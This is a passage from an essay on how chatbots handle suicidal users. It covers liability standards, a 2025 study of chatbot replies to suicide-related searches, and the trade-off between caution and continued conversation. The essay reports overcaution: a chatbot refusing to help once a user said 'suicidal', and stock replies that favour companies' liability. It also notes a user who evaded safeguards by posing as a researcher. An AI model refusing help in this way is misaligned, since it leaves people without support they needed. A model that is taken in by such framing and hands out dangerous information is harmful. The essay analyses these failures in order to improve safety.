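A fairer standard would judge a chatbot on what it can control. It should notice signs of risk, ask about them plainly, respond to the answer, withhold dangerous information and make human help easier to reach. Companies shouldn't have to foresee the death of a user who gave no sign of risk, but they also shouldn't be able to use the unpredictability of suicide as an excuse when a user disclosed a plan and the chatbot carried on with the task.

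There are far too few clinicians to call everyone who expresses suicidal thoughts, so a service has to set priorities. The British guidance suggests doing this by asking people what they need and whether they feel safe now, while still offering some support to those who don't get a call.

### When caution teaches people to hide

All of these safeguards depend on people writing honestly, and a cautious chatbot can make them less willing to do so. Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues (2025) report an early example in *The Goldilocks Zone*. Between February and May 2024, they sent five chatbots ten suicide-related searches, some taken from people who later went to hospital, running each search three times. Of the 150 replies, 79% were supportive, but only 24% gave a crisis line number and 4% included anything from proven methods of suicide prevention. The 5% that were harmful all came from Microsoft's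 Bing Copilot.

Caution can backfire, as one comparison in the study shows. When the team told ChatGPT that they felt depressed and asked how to think more positively, it gave detailed, evidence-based advice. When they replaced "depressed" with "suicidal", it said it wasn't equipped to help and told them to talk to someone else. A user who tried both would learn that leaving out the word gets a better answer. Van Meter and colleagues argued that such stock replies put limiting companies' legal liability ahead of public health.

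Current chatbots are less abrupt, but people still have reasons to hide suicidal thoughts from them. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a writer who, while actively suicidal, got around a chatbot's safeguards by denying that he was and presenting his question as research. Stricter refusals might have protected him that day, or might have led him to invent a better story. As users learn to disguise their purpose, the classifier gets less evidence of risk, and tests based on open disclosures become a worse guide to its performance.

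A stricter crisis policy could mean that fewer suicidal users reach help, and the company might not notice. Suppose 1,000 users are suicidal, 600 of them tell the chatbot, and one in ten of those, or 60 people, then reaches human help. The company then introduces a stricter policy that doubles the share reaching help to one in five, but users hear about it and only 250 now disclose. The company would see its referral success rate double, although only 50 people reached help and the number hiding their thoughts rose from 400 to 750. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

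The case for tolerating some risk is that a person who keeps talking can still change their mind, make a safety plan or agree to call someone. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that cutting off a user in crisis may itself be harmful. Crisis line helpers similarly accept that a caller may be in danger and spend the call trying to win their cooperation, although the American network's policy also requires helpers to start life-saving services in some cases.

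A chatbot that keeps a suicidal person talking may not bring them any closer to help. The conversation can take the place of telling a friend or therapist, and safeguards can weaken as it goes on. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer long conversations, so they may be too quick to believe that continuing is good for the user. A counsellor who accepts some risk by continuing to talk can call a supervisor or send help if the caller gets worse, but most chatbots can do neither.

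The argument for staying in the conversation is strong only if the chatbot uses the time well. It can refuse to give dangerous information or write a farewell note and still keep talking to the person who asked. It can also bring up human help again, ask what is putting the user off and suggest a different person to contact. This would remove much of the conflict between caution and openness.

Even with a better classifier, a company would still have to decide whether to contact someone without consent when an adult discloses a suicide plan and declines every offer of help. It would have to weigh the chance of saving that person's life against the risk that others become less honest, knowing that a policy of never making contact protects trust but may leave someone to die.
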